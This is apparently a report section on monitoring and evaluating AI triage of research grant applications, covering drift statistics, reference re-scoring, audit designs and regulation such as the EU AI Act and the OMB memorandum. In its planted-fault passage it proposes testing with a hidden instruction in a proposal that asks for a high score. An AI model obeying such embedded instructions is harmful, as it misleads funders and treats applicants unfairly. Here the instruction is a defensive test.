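| Changes by the vendor | Re-scoring the fixed set; repeat scoring; planted faults |

### How a small shift moves a fixed cut-off

In the first EPSRC call that Thelwall and colleagues studied, the best model's scores averaged 4.70 out of 6, with a standard deviation of 0.29. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the funder removes the lowest 20%, the cut-off is 4.70 − 0.84 × 0.29, or about 4.46.

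An update can change how many applications a cut-off removes even when the applications are no better or worse. In this call, which had 524 applications, the cut-off removes 105. If an update lowered every score by 0.1, the same cut-off would remove 162 (31%). If it raised every score by 0.1, the cut-off would remove 62 (12%).

The two ESRC calls in the same study show how much scores can change even when the model stays the same. The model's average rose from 4.61 in the first call to 4.86 in the second, while the human reviewers' average fell from 4.27 to 4.09. A cut-off set to remove 20% of the first call would have removed only about 1.5% of the second, or 11 of 752 applications. One possible reason is that the researchers received the second call as plain text but had to convert the first from PDF files, though nobody has tested this. The two EPSRC calls were much more alike, and the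 same kind of cut-off set on the first would have removed about 19% of the second.

A funder can avoid such swings by removing the lowest-ranked 20% instead of everything below a fixed score. If all scores fall by the same amount, the ranking and the removals stay the same. But the share removed will then be 20% every year, so the funder can no longer use it to detect a change.

Suppose a call has two equally large fields with the same distribution of scores, and an update lowers the scores in one field by 0.2. Cutting the lowest-ranked 20% of applications still removes 20% overall, but it now removes 29% of the applications in that field and 11% in the other. It would also remove 20% if the whole pool improved and far fewer than 20% of the applications were weak.

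### Re-scoring a fixed reference set

The most informative check is to keep a set of old applications and have the system score them again before every call. These applications never change, so if their scores move, the model or the software around it must have changed. If their scores stay the same while those of new applications move, the cause is the new applications or how they reach the model. When both move, the funder can subtract the shift in the old applications' scores from the shift in the new ones to estimate how much came from the applicants.

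Re-scoring 100 applications is enough to detect fairly small shifts in the average score. In the worst case, where the whole spread of 0.29 in the EPSRC scores came from random differences between runs, it would measure the average shift to within about 0.08. In practice, the measurement would be more precise because much of the spread reflects real differences between applications.

The average score can stay the same while some scores rise and others fall, so the funder should also count how many reference applications cross the cut-off. The reference set should therefore include plenty of applications near the cut-off, as well as a few past winners that were unlike the usual ones and applications from every major field. It has to stay out of the training data, or a retrained model may have learned the verdicts on those applications. The funder also needs to run some of the original files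 through the whole process, since a new PDF converter could change the scores even if the model stays the same.

The variation between identical runs can also grow, even if the average stays the same. In the planted-fault study by Thorne and colleagues, scores from repeated one-pass reviews of the same text had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points on a six-point scale. Averaging ten runs would reduce this to about 0.3. A funder can score 30 reference applications five times each, calculate the standard deviation for each application, and compare the results with last year's.

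A funder can test whether the system still detects the faults it used to by planting known faults, such as a missing budget justification, in copies of old proposals and recording which ones the system criticises or marks down. The change in the detection rate from year to year matters more than the rate itself, as Thorne and colleagues' system missed most faults to begin with. If a funder planted 42 faults in each of six proposals and the system detected 21% of them, the rate would have to fall to about 14% before the drop clearly exceeded chance. One of the planted faults should be a hidden instruction to give the proposal a high score.

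### Comparing score distributions

For new applications, the funder can compare this year's scores with last year's. The population stability index (PSI), which lenders use to check credit scores, first divides last year's scores into bands. If e is the share of last year's applications in a band and a is this year's share, then

PSI = the sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

The table applies this to the EPSRC example after a fall of 0.1, using five bands that each held a fifth of last year's scores.

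| Band | Last year (e) | This year (a) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 31.0% | 0.048 |
| Second | 20% | 22.7% | 0.003 |
| Middle | 20% | 18.9% | 0.001 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15.7% | 0.010 |
| Highest | 20% | 11.8% | 0.044 |

The total is 0.11. A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change, so a shift that raises removals by half would fall just outside the stable range. The rule also doesn't adjust for the number of applications. If nothing had really changed, the index would exceed 0.1 by chance about 29% of the time with 100 applications in each year, but almost never with 500.

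The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes sample size into account. It compares the share of applications at or below each possible score in the two years and uses the largest gap, which is about 14 percentage points in the example. With n applications in each year, a gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 8 points for 524 applications but 19 points for 100. The test would therefore detect the shift in the larger call but probably miss it in the smaller one. *You've Changed* (2025) applies the same test to model-generated text to check whether the model behind an API has changed.

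Both measures cover the whole call, so they could miss a change that affects only one group. Calculating flag rates by field, gender, language and institution, before and after the human check, can reveal such a change.

However, small groups produce many false alarms. If the system flags 10% of a field with 100 applications, the rate could easily fall anywhere from 4% to 16% in another year by chance. A funder that tested 20 unrelated groups at the 5% level would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm each year. It should choose a few groups in advance and pool several years of data for the small ones. A real difference in flag rates shows the funder where to concentrate its audits, but it does not prove bias, since the applications may differ in quality.

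### Pinning the version and keeping a log

Version pinning means requesting a specific, dated version of a model instead of whichever one the vendor currently offers. It prevents planned upgrades from taking effect during a funding call, but the funder still has to trust the vendor.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, monitored 53 connections for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. In one case, the company's changelog confirmed that requests for a named 7-billion-parameter model now went to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters. The paper also mentions faults at Anthropic in 2025 that worsened the answers to as many as 16% of requests to one of its models and went undetected for weeks. Pinning the model version would not have helped, because nobody had chosen a new one.

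Outsiders can detect such changes cheaply. In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the model the letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. These probabilities vary slightly even between identical requests, partly because the computers process many users' requests together, so the researchers tested whether the averages had changed. They pooled the old and new readings, split them at random into two groups many times, and counted how often the random groups differed as much as the real ones. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

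Fewer than a quarter of the connections tested on one large marketplace revealed these probabilities. The method in the 2026 paper needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts for which two answers are almost equally likely, so even a tiny change in the model changes which answer it tends to give. The researchers found such prompts for 78% of the connections they tested. Both methods can react to changes too small to matter for grant decisions, so after an alarm the funder should re-score the reference set before deciding whether to halt the system.

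A funder that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can check that the model file is identical to the one it tested. It still has to record the versions of the surrounding software, because that software and the hardware can also affect the output.

The log should hold, for each application, the exact text that went into the model, the instructions, the model version and settings, every raw score, the cut-off, the flag and each checker's decision. Staff can then rerun an old application and check whether it gets the same score. If a change went unnoticed at first, they can also work out which applicants it affected. Participants in the workshops behind the NIST report by Rao and colleagues complained that logs are hard to assemble when a system's parts run in different places. A funder may have this problem if one company converts the files, another hosts the model and its own grants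 database stores the decisions. The log contains confidential research ideas, so it needs the same protection as the applications.

### Watching for change over time

Some funders accept applications all year. Each monthly batch may be too small to reveal a shift, but several slightly low months in a row can. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up these small deviations. To watch for falling scores, the funder calculates after each batch

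Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (m − xₜ) − k)

Here m is the normal average, xₜ is the average of the new batch, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero and cannot go below it. If the sum exceeds a limit h, the funder investigates. A second chart with the signs reversed detects rising scores.

Suppose 50 applications arrive each month, with the same mean and spread as in the EPSRC example. Monthly averages would vary around 4.70 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. A common choice is to set k at half the standard deviation (0.02) and h at four times the standard deviation (0.16).

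| Month | Average score | m − x − k | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.72 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.69 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.65 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 4.66 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 4.63 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 4.67 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 4.64 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 4.65 | 0.03 | 0.18 (alarm) |

No month is more than two standard deviations below normal, so a funder that looked at each month separately would have seen nothing unusual. With these settings, a false alarm occurs on average about once every 336 monthly batches, or once every 28 years. A lasting fall of one standard deviation takes about eight batches to detect.

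Ordinary significance tests produce too many false alarms when they are used for repeated checks. If a funder tests 12 separate monthly batches at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changed. The 2025 study of API changes collected more than 1.7 million readings, so testing each one at the 5% level would have produced around 85,000 false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only if a reading was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms.

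Sequential tests solve this problem more precisely because they remain valid however often someone checks the results. One version suits the audit samples from the previous section. Suppose the elusion rate was 2% in the shadow run and the funder wants to know if it has risen to about 10%. The funder starts with the number 1, multiplies it by 5 (10% ÷ 2%) each time an audit finds a wrong removal, and multiplies it by 0.918 (90% ÷ 98%) each time an audit confirms a removal. If the true rate is still 2% or lower, the chance that the number ever reaches 20 is at most 5% (1 ÷ 20).

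If the 5th, 12th and 18th audits find errors, the number is about 3.6 after the first error, 10.7 after the second and 35 after the third. The funder can then suspend the system without auditing the rest of the sample. It can also carry the number over to the next round and continue auditing.

### What suits a funder with one call a year

Control charts are of little use to a funder with one call a year, because collecting eight batches would take eight years. But all the applications in an annual call arrive at once, so the funder can compare two calls before it removes anyone. With 500 applications in each call, that single comparison would easily reveal a shift of 0.1.

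Staff do the most important work before the deadline. They lock the system's version, re-score the reference set, run the planted faults and check whether repeated scores are consistent. They also decide in advance how much change is too much. For instance, they might decide not to use the flags if more than five of 100 reference applications cross the cut-off. Participants in the NIST workshops asked for such thresholds, but Rao and colleagues found no trusted standards for monitoring, so each funder has to set its own. The limit should account for how many applications cross when staff run the unchanged system twice.

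Once the call closes, the funder should score all applications within a few days, then re-score part of the reference set. At the average rate in the 2025 study, the chance of a vendor change is about 3% during a two-week scoring period, compared with 58% over the year between calls. After scoring, staff compare the score distribution and flag rates with last year's, and look into any large difference before the flags go to the checkers.

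A funder that retrains its own model every year, as the “la Caixa” Foundation does, already knows that the system has changed and needs to find out how. It can run both the old and new versions on the new applications. If only one version flags an application, the funder can send that application to peer review, which protects the applicant and provides evidence about which version is better.

### Estimating performance without new verdicts

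Checks on scores and flags can detect a changed distribution, but a change does not necessarily mean that decisions have become worse. If applicants write better proposals, scores should rise and the system should flag fewer of them.

Decisions can also get worse while the distribution of scores stays the same. If an update kept the same set of scores but assigned them to applications at random, the PSI would be zero. By the earlier estimate from the British results, a system that removes 10 of 100 applications would then lose about two of the reviewers' top 20 instead of one. Rescoring the reference set would reveal this failure, but not a change in what reviewers value, because the model would give the old applications the same scores as before.

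Some monitoring methods are meant to estimate a model's accuracy without any new verdicts. The simplest adds up the model's probabilities. If a model gives each of 80 removed applications a 5% chance of deserving review, the estimate is four wrong removals. This works if the probabilities are accurate and applications of a given kind still deserve review as often as they used to. Under those conditions, it still works when the mix of applications changes, for example when more come from a field where the model is less certain.

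AI-written applications could easily break the second condition. Suppose that in past rounds 10% of clumsily written proposals deserved to stay, and the model learned this. In a later round, most applicants polish their text with AI. Only 20 proposals are still clumsily written, mostly by researchers who avoid such tools, and eight of the 20 deserve to stay. If the model removed all 20, it would estimate that two were removed wrongly, when the true number is eight. The funder couldn't detect this error from the texts or the scores.

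According to the research that Rao and colleagues cite on this problem, correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable after deployment, and monitoring needs methods that rely on fewer of them. Prediction-powered inference, which corrects the model's estimates with a small audit, fits that description better than methods that use no correct answers.

A funder can use its own records to test a supplier's claim. It gives the supplier several old rounds with reviewers' verdicts and a later round without them, asks for an estimate of the wrong removals in the later round, and compares that estimate with the reviewers' decisions. Winners are too rare to test on alone, so the test should count every application that reviewers scored above the threshold. The later round also has to date from after AI writing became common, because that is the change most likely to cause trouble. The "la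 Caixa" Foundation could not run this test on complete records, because the last round in which every eligible proposal received a peer review was in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. For later rounds, it would need verdicts from an audit sample.

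## How can a funder find out whether AI support improves its decisions?

Audits and drift checks measure the AI system, but a funder also needs to know whether the whole process (the model, the people who check it and the panel) makes better decisions with the AI than without it. A good model does not guarantee better decisions. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) notes that in other studies AI outperformed people working alone by up to 15.5 percentage points, yet people with its help did not necessarily do better. In the paper's own experiment, an AI that presented evidence for and against each option did not improve decisions either.

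The answer also depends on what the funder would do instead. UKRI wants to cut its processing times by at least 50% by 2031. A pilot of distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals, has already cut the time from deadline to decision by between 53% and 65%, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. The Dam Foundation shortened average waiting times by more than 60% by processing applications continuously, according to RoRI's *AFIRE Funders’ Forum Event series (2024-2025)*. A funder that compares AI only with its old procedure may credit the AI with a gain that it could have made through reforms like these.

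### Replaying past decisions

UKRI has not yet published results from its planned retrospective trial of AI on past applications. Neither its announcement of the trial nor its page *Improving the funding service*, last updated on 10 September 2026, specifies the applications, the model or the result that would count as success.

The closest thing to a result is the British scoring test by Thelwall and colleagues, which came from a UKRI-funded project. UKRI's *Data for Metascience Successful Projects* (2025) lists three AI roles for the project to examine: desk rejecter, reviewer, and meta-reviewer that draws on the other reviews. Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* adds a fourth, in which specialist agents each score one criterion, and describes a plan to simulate real panels and measure how consistent their decisions are. The published test covers only scoring. It could not examine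 the actual decisions because restrictions in UKRI's systems kept the researchers from getting the final panel scores. UKRI's own trial will need those scores, or at least a list of the winning applications.

A retrospective comparison is cheap and puts no applicant at risk, and a funder can repeat it with several models on the same applications. It can show which past winners a model would have removed, but not how checkers or panels would have reacted to the model's advice.

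Using old applications causes two further problems. First, funders publish their awards, so a model trained after the announcement may have seen the winners in its training data. The funder should choose a model whose training data end before the announcement. Second, the old applications may no longer resemble new ones. The Innovation Research Caucus' *Rebuilding the Assessment System* reports that four in five applicants to Innovate UK, UKRI's agency for business innovation, now use generative AI to prepare their bids. It argues that this makes it less clear what assessment scores measure.

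### Running two tracks side by side

In a parallel track, two processes assess the same new applications, but only one affects the decision. The simplest version is a shadow run. UKRI is taking part in one that tests people instead of software, a desk-rejection experiment that RoRI coordinates across several funders. The usual review continues while each funder's staff separately try to identify the applications that will fail. According to UKRI's *Desk Rejection Shadow Experiment*, staff enter their scores in a spreadsheet, and the team replaces the names of the staff and the call with codes. UKRI then shares only the scores with RoRI, so that the funders can combine them into a larger sample.

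An AI triage model could easily be added to this experiment. Staff triage is a realistic alternative to AI triage, and UKRI is considering both. If the model scored the same applications as the staff, UKRI could see whether the model or the staff missed fewer of the proposals that reviewers later supported. No such addition has been announced.

In a more ambitious parallel track, a second panel works with AI support while the first works without it. The funder can compare the two processes only on the applications where the panels disagree. Suppose each panel shortlists 75 of 500 applications, and 50 are on both lists. That leaves 25 that only the AI-supported panel chose and 25 that only the ordinary panel chose. The funder can randomly pair each application in one group with one in the other, then ask new reviewers, who don't know which panel chose which, to pick the better proposal in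 each pair. The reviewers would have to favour the same panel's choices in at least 18 of the 25 pairs for chance to be an unlikely explanation. If they were as inconsistent as the reviewers in the British test, the funder probably couldn't detect a modest improvement from a single round.

Parallel panels also cost twice as much, and the members of the one that doesn't count may take less care.

### Assigning AI support at random

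Random assignment gives the strongest evidence about cause and effect. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes randomly choosing the cases in which human decision-makers receive an AI recommendation. People still make every decision, so a funder that rules out automated decisions can use this design.

Random assignment also reduces the selective labels problem, which is that nobody sees how rejected projects would have turned out. Suppose a funder divides its applications at random into two halves, uses AI support for only one, and funds 12 projects from each. Eight of the 12 chosen with AI support succeed, compared with six of the 12 chosen without it. Each half should have contained about the same number of projects that would succeed if funded. If that number was 20, the AI-supported process missed 12 and the other missed 14. If it was 40, they missed 32 and 34. Either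 way, the AI-supported process missed about two fewer, and the funder can estimate this difference without knowing the outcome of any rejected project.

A difference of eight to six could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60%, the funder would need about 390 grants in each group, which would take more than 30 years at 12 a year. Outcomes that can be measured sooner, such as review time, can need fewer cases. If a review takes four hours on average, with a standard deviation of two hours, about 250 reviews in each group would be enough to detect a saving of half an hour. A call with 500 applications and three reviews for each would produce 1,500 reviews.

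The two halves need separate budgets or shortlists. If they compete for the same money and the AI makes reviewers more generous, the AI-supported half will win grants that would otherwise have gone to the other half. Applicants shouldn't know which half they are in, which the funder can ensure by drawing lots after the deadline.

If the AI's advice could change how panel members judge later proposals without it, the funder has to randomise whole panels, and most funders have few panels. The ”la Caixa” Foundation's Health Research Call has five fields. If each field had one panel and two of the five received AI support, there would be only ten ways to choose the two, so even the most favourable result would have a one in ten chance of occurring if the AI made no difference. Swapping which panels get support the next year would help, because the funder could then compare each panel's decisions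 with and without it.

### Why agreement with past panels is a weak goal

The easiest measure of success in any of these designs is how often the AI agrees with human panels, but this doesn't show whether the AI improves decisions. Improvements and mistakes would both appear as disagreements, and a system that always agreed with the panel could save time without improving any decision.

A system can also reach high agreement with a panel by copying the panel's prejudices. Sandström and Thelwall tested their models on Swedish fellowships. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold had reported in 1997 that women applying for these fellowships needed to be far more productive than men to get the same competence score. A model that matched those scores perfectly would have reproduced that disparity.

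The best model in the Swedish test reached only 56% of the correlation between reviewers, but noise in the human scores limits how closely any system can match them. With the average of three British reviewers, the limit is a correlation of about 0.70. The funder should be suspicious of a system that exceeds such a limit, because it may have been exposed to the results or learned errors that the reviewers share.

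Panels also do work that individual scores don't capture. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panels may discard biased or inexpert reviews, or balance qualitative and quantitative projects. They also suggest that human experts may be more open to an emerging problem, such as a new virus. In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave describes a related fear that the prompts given to AI reviewers at journals will lock in whichever views dominated a discipline when AI review was introduced.

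Agreement with past panels is still useful as a minimum check. If a system removes many proposals that past panels wanted to keep, as the language model in the Indian test did, the funder needs a very good explanation before trying it on real applicants.

### What to measure instead

Later publications and impact come closest to what a funder cares about, but they take years to appear, favour some fields, depend partly on luck and exist only for funded projects. They are most useful in a randomised comparison, where luck should affect both groups equally.

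A funder can measure the novelty and spread of its portfolio as soon as the shortlist is ready. King and Worthington's study found that AI reviews of papers were better than human ones, but they warn that AI could push science towards "homogenous arguments and conclusions", according to Times Higher Education. Mari Moora of the University of Tartu asked the Estonian Research Council to analyse the effect on different fields and methods, and on new or risky ideas, as ERR reported. A funder can compare shortlists made with and without AI by the share of first-time applicants, the mix of methods and the similarity of the proposals' texts. It should not try to maximise variety, because a lottery would also produce a varied shortlist. A fall in variety is a reason to look at what the AI-supported process left out.

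Reviewer time is the easiest outcome to measure and the one funders are most likely to overrate. When a funder calculates the time saved, it has to include the hours of the people who check flags, run audits and answer complaints. Time to decision is a different measure, because distributed peer review can speed up decisions while moving the work to applicants.

Applicants' trust matters because researchers have to accept the results and keep applying. Moora pointed out that an expert who judges a proposal takes personal responsibility and risks their reputation, whereas an applicant can hardly tell what an AI's assessment was based on. Stafford (2026) reports in *Funder Experiments, Experimental Funders* that RoRI has a study of what makes funders' experiments more or less acceptable to researchers. A funder that surveys its own applicants should do so before announcing the results, because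 afterwards winners will be happier than losers whatever the process. A survey can't replace an audit, since applicants can trust a bad system or distrust a good one.

Successful appeals are the weakest of these measures. UKRI's *How we make decisions* states that funding decisions are final, and the ”la Caixa” Foundation doesn't allow appeals either. A funder that doesn't allow appeals will record no successful ones, however many mistakes it makes. Where appeals are allowed, the number depends on what applicants know about the decision and whether they think appealing is worth the effort. Each successful appeal is worth investigating, but the total doesn't show how often the funder makes mistakes.

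### What RoRI recommends and what it has tested

*Funding by Algorithm*, RoRI's 2025 handbook, has the most detailed evaluation advice written for research funders. It recommends that funders periodically assess some cases without AI and compare the results. They should also check whether the tool's scope has shifted, for instance because a model built for biomedical proposals now receives social science proposals. Staff should be able to report errors as they occur, so that somebody can look for patterns.

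The handbook also recommends recording every update and every change to the parameters or training data, so that past decisions can still be interpreted. It suggests retraining models on recent proposals to keep up with new research areas, and benchmarking them against newer models. In triage, however, retraining a system on its own decisions to remove proposals can reinforce its errors, as described earlier.

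The section containing this advice doesn't specify how many cases to check by hand, how often to check them, or how far accuracy may fall before the funder retrains or stops the system. It also doesn't say how much better a newer model must be to justify a switch. These omissions are understandable in a handbook that covers topics from reviewer matching to publication tracking, but they mean each funder has to work out these numbers itself.

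Funders vary widely in how they evaluate AI that matches reviewers to proposals. *Funder experimentation with AI* (Stafford, 2026) describes three cases. At the Swiss National Science Foundation, people also chose at least one of the AI's suggested reviewers for more than eight in ten proposals. People at the ”la Caixa” Foundation review 10% of the matches, and the foundation tracks the share of reviewers who declare a lack of expertise on a proposal they receive. That share has stayed at about 20% a year, which suggests that the matching has not got worse but doesn't show whether it is better than matching by hand. The third funder uses a commercial tool called Prophy and did not formally evaluate it.

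RoRI tries to produce stronger evidence through AFIRE, a programme of experiments with research funding that began in 2024 and will run until the end of 2027. Stafford, who leads it, defines an experiment as principled (its design allows conclusions about causes), planned (the team declares the main outcome and the analysis in advance) and public (the team shares the results whatever they are). UKRI has not yet publicly declared the main outcome and the analysis for its retrospective trial.

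AFIRE's most developed work is on peer review and grant lotteries, not AI. According to RoRI's *AFIRE*, it has supported a trial of distributed peer review at the Volkswagen Foundation, which led to a paper and a practical guide for other funders. It is also working on a standard set of outcomes for experiments that award some grants by lottery. A similar set for AI support would let funders compare their results.

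AFIRE has run one test of AI itself, at the Metascience 2025 conference in London. Organisers had used keywords to assign 441 submissions to 25 reviewers, with three reviewers per submission, and the reviewers rated how suitable they were to review the submissions they received. After the programme was final, the researchers used a language model to score how well each reviewer matched each submission. These scores predicted the reviewers' ratings, so the researchers could estimate how much the best possible matching would have improved suitability. Stafford's answer to whether language models can help with matching is "maybe", which is fair because nobody reviewed submissions under the AI's assignments and the improvement is only a prediction.

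### A plan for 500 applications a year

The following plan combines methods from this and earlier sections. It is not an established standard, and a funder would have to adjust the numbers. It assumes one call a year with 500 applications, three reviews per application, a shortlist of 75, and 25 grants. The model flags about 100 applications, and two checkers read each of these and confirm about 65 removals.

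| When | Check | Owner | Result that pauses triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, before live use | Shadow run on a full call | Independent evaluator | More than 3 of the 65 intended removals reach the shortlist |
| Before each call | Lock the version; re-score 100 old applications | Data team | More than 5 cross the cut-off |
| Before each call | Compare the call's fields, form and criteria with those tested | Programme manager | Any untested field or criterion (pause for the applications affected) |
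| During, before checkers see flags | Compare the number of flags with last year's | Data team | A change of more than 25, until someone explains it |
| During | Log of errors reported by staff | Programme manager | Any fault in reading applications that affects more than one |
| During | Full review of 30 random removals, unmarked | Independent evaluator | 3 or more reach the shortlist |
| After | Total hours, variety of the shortlist, removals by group | Independent evaluator | No net saving of time, or an unexplained gap between groups |

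The independent evaluator should not have built or bought the system, and should be able to pause it without asking the people who did. The funder should publish the limits before the call opens, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad result later.

Before the shadow run, a retrospective test on past calls can rule out poor models with little effort. In the shadow run, the limit of three separates good systems from useless ones fairly well. If 2% of the removals would have reached the shortlist, the system would pass about 96% of the time. If the system removed applications at random, 15% of the removals would have reached the shortlist, and it would pass less than 1% of the time. The ”la Caixa” system would have passed easily, with one finalist among 86 intended removals.

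The yearly audit is less reliable because it is smaller. A system with a true rate of 2% would trigger a pause by mistake in about one year in 50. A system no better than a random draw would trigger one 85% of the time, and a system with a true rate of 10% only 59% of the time. The funder should therefore also combine the audit results from several years. If a single audited application wins a grant, the funder has reason to investigate but not to pause the system.

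If neither the model nor the applications changed, the number of flags would reach the limit of 25 by chance in about one year out of 20. The flag limit and the audit together would cause an unnecessary pause roughly once every 14 years.

A pause has to help the applicants in the current call. If three audited removals reach the shortlist, the other 35 removed applications should also go to peer review, which means 105 extra reviews at short notice. A funder that hasn't arranged reviewers in advance is likely to find reasons not to pause.

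Under this plan, triage also saves little time in a call of this size. Because 30 of the 65 removals go to review anyway, triage saves 105 of 1,500 reviews, or 7%, while the checkers do 200 shorter readings. If a reading takes a quarter as long as a review, the net saving is less than 4%, before counting the staff's own hours. If it takes more than about half as long, triage takes more time than it saves.

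## Which rules require monitoring, and do they reach grant decisions?

A funder could adopt a plan like the one above voluntarily, but hardly any rules would require it to. Governments wrote their main rules on automated decisions with welfare benefits, jobs, credit and policing in mind, and research grants often fit the definitions poorly.

| Rule | Monitoring it requires | Whom it binds | Since when | Does it cover AI triage of grants? |
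|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Continuing checks on high-risk systems | Those who provide or use them | December 2027 | Probably not |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | None directly, but people must have a real say in significant decisions | Organisations that process personal data | May 2018 | Possibly |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Testing and periodic human review of high-impact AI | Federal agencies | April 2026 | Yes, if the AI's output is the main basis for a decision |
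| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Scheduled monitoring of outcomes | Federal institutions | April 2020 | Yes, at federal funders |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | None, only a public description | Government departments and some other public bodies | 2024 | Unclear for UKRI |

### The EU's AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed by purpose in Annex III. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name.

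Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign competent people to oversee the system and to monitor how it operates. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the authorities. It must also keep the system's logs for a suitable period of at least six months. A funder with one call a year would need to keep them longer to compare two rounds.

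A foundation that hired contractors to build its own triage tool would probably be both provider and deployer. But neither article requires anyone to review a random sample of rejected applications, so a funder could comply without learning how many good ones it had rejected.

Grant triage probably isn't high-risk under the Act. The closest entry in Annex III covers systems that public authorities use, or others use on their behalf, to decide who is eligible for "essential public assistance benefits and services". The Act's preamble gives healthcare, social security and housing assistance as examples. The "la Caixa" Foundation's system seems to fall outside this entry because the foundation is private, the system assesses projects, and a research grant is not public assistance.

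Carbonell Cortés and colleagues also conclude, in a footnote, that their system isn't high-risk. They have an interest in that conclusion, but the text of the Act supports it. They still used some of the high-risk requirements as a guide, including the rule that human overseers must be free to disregard the system's output.

A public funder such as the Estonian Research Council would meet the condition about public authorities but not the one about essential assistance. Amsterdam's Smart Check, which selected welfare applications for investigation, would very likely have counted as high-risk.

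Fellowships are a harder case because Annex III also covers software that selects people for jobs or decides who gets into education. A grant that pays a named researcher's salary is somewhat like a job, and a doctoral scholarship is somewhat like a university place. Nobody has been able to test this reading in practice, because the duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

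### What counts as real human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person explicitly consents, but the organisation must then let them ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

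Losing the chance of a grant may or may not be significant enough. The "la Caixa" Foundation's current rules strengthen the applicants' case because a removal also triggers a one-year ban on leading another proposal. Leaving personal data out of the model's input does not settle the matter, because the foundation still links each result to a named applicant.

Having a person merely sign off on the software's output does not exempt a decision from Article 22. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require meaningful oversight by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By analogy, a triage flag might count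 as the decision if checkers nearly always confirmed it.

The "la Caixa" checkers had full discretion and rejected 36% of the flags in 2023, which is good evidence that they had a real say. But Carbonell Cortés and colleagues describe the checkers' evaluation as shallow, so it might not satisfy the requirement to consider all the relevant data.

A funder that relies on human involvement to comply with Article 22 should be able to prove that involvement, so it has a legal reason to record each checker's decisions, even though the article does not require anyone to measure accuracy. The override rate is more useful for checking whether human involvement is real than for measuring errors. A rate of zero over hundreds of flags would suggest that the checkers had no real influence, even if every flag was right.

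Britain has loosened its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may make many significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, but they must tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In the UKRI-funded cybersecurity call, AI removed half of the applications before anyone read them. If losing a grant is a significant effect, individual applicants could have demanded human review as a right, without waiting for a public backlash.

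### The American memorandum

The White House's budget office, OMB, sets the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which it issued on 3 April 2025.

The memorandum requires agencies to monitor "high-impact" AI through testing and periodic human review, where feasible. The monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after deployment, and changes in its data or context of use. This covers most of the sources of drift described earlier. But OMB doesn't specify a sample size, a schedule or an acceptable error rate, and it doesn't mention wrongly rejected applications.

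Agencies must also test a high-impact system before launch, have someone outside the development team review its impact assessment, and offer affected people a human review and an appeal where appropriate. If a system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it.

AI is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These interests include an individual's or entity's access to education, employment "and other programs", and to critical government resources or services. Covering entities matters because the formal applicant for a grant is often a university. A grant programme could easily fit this definition.

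Whether the output is a principal basis depends on how officials use it. A triage flag would probably qualify if two checkers only skimmed the application before confirming the flag. ARPA-H could more plausibly argue that its summaries don't qualify, because its experts make the evaluation, but an expert who reads only the summary relies on it almost entirely. OMB states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency can't avoid the duties just by putting a person at the end of the process.

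OMB also lists uses it presumes to be high-impact, including decisions on loans, public housing and continued eligibility for benefits. If an agency decides that one of those uses is not high-impact, an official must explain why in writing. Research grants are not on the list, so an agency can classify its grant triage as lower-impact without a written explanation.

Agencies can avoid the requirements in two other ways. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work, but must report the waiver to OMB. Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer approves them. The agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable and let people opt out where possible. But real applications can be rejected during a pilot, so this exemption could remove monitoring when the funder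 knows least about the system's errors.

### Compliance in 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress and reported their answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Some, including the Labor Department, NASA and the State Department, had met the requirements, according to FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*. Others had reclassified some of their systems or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

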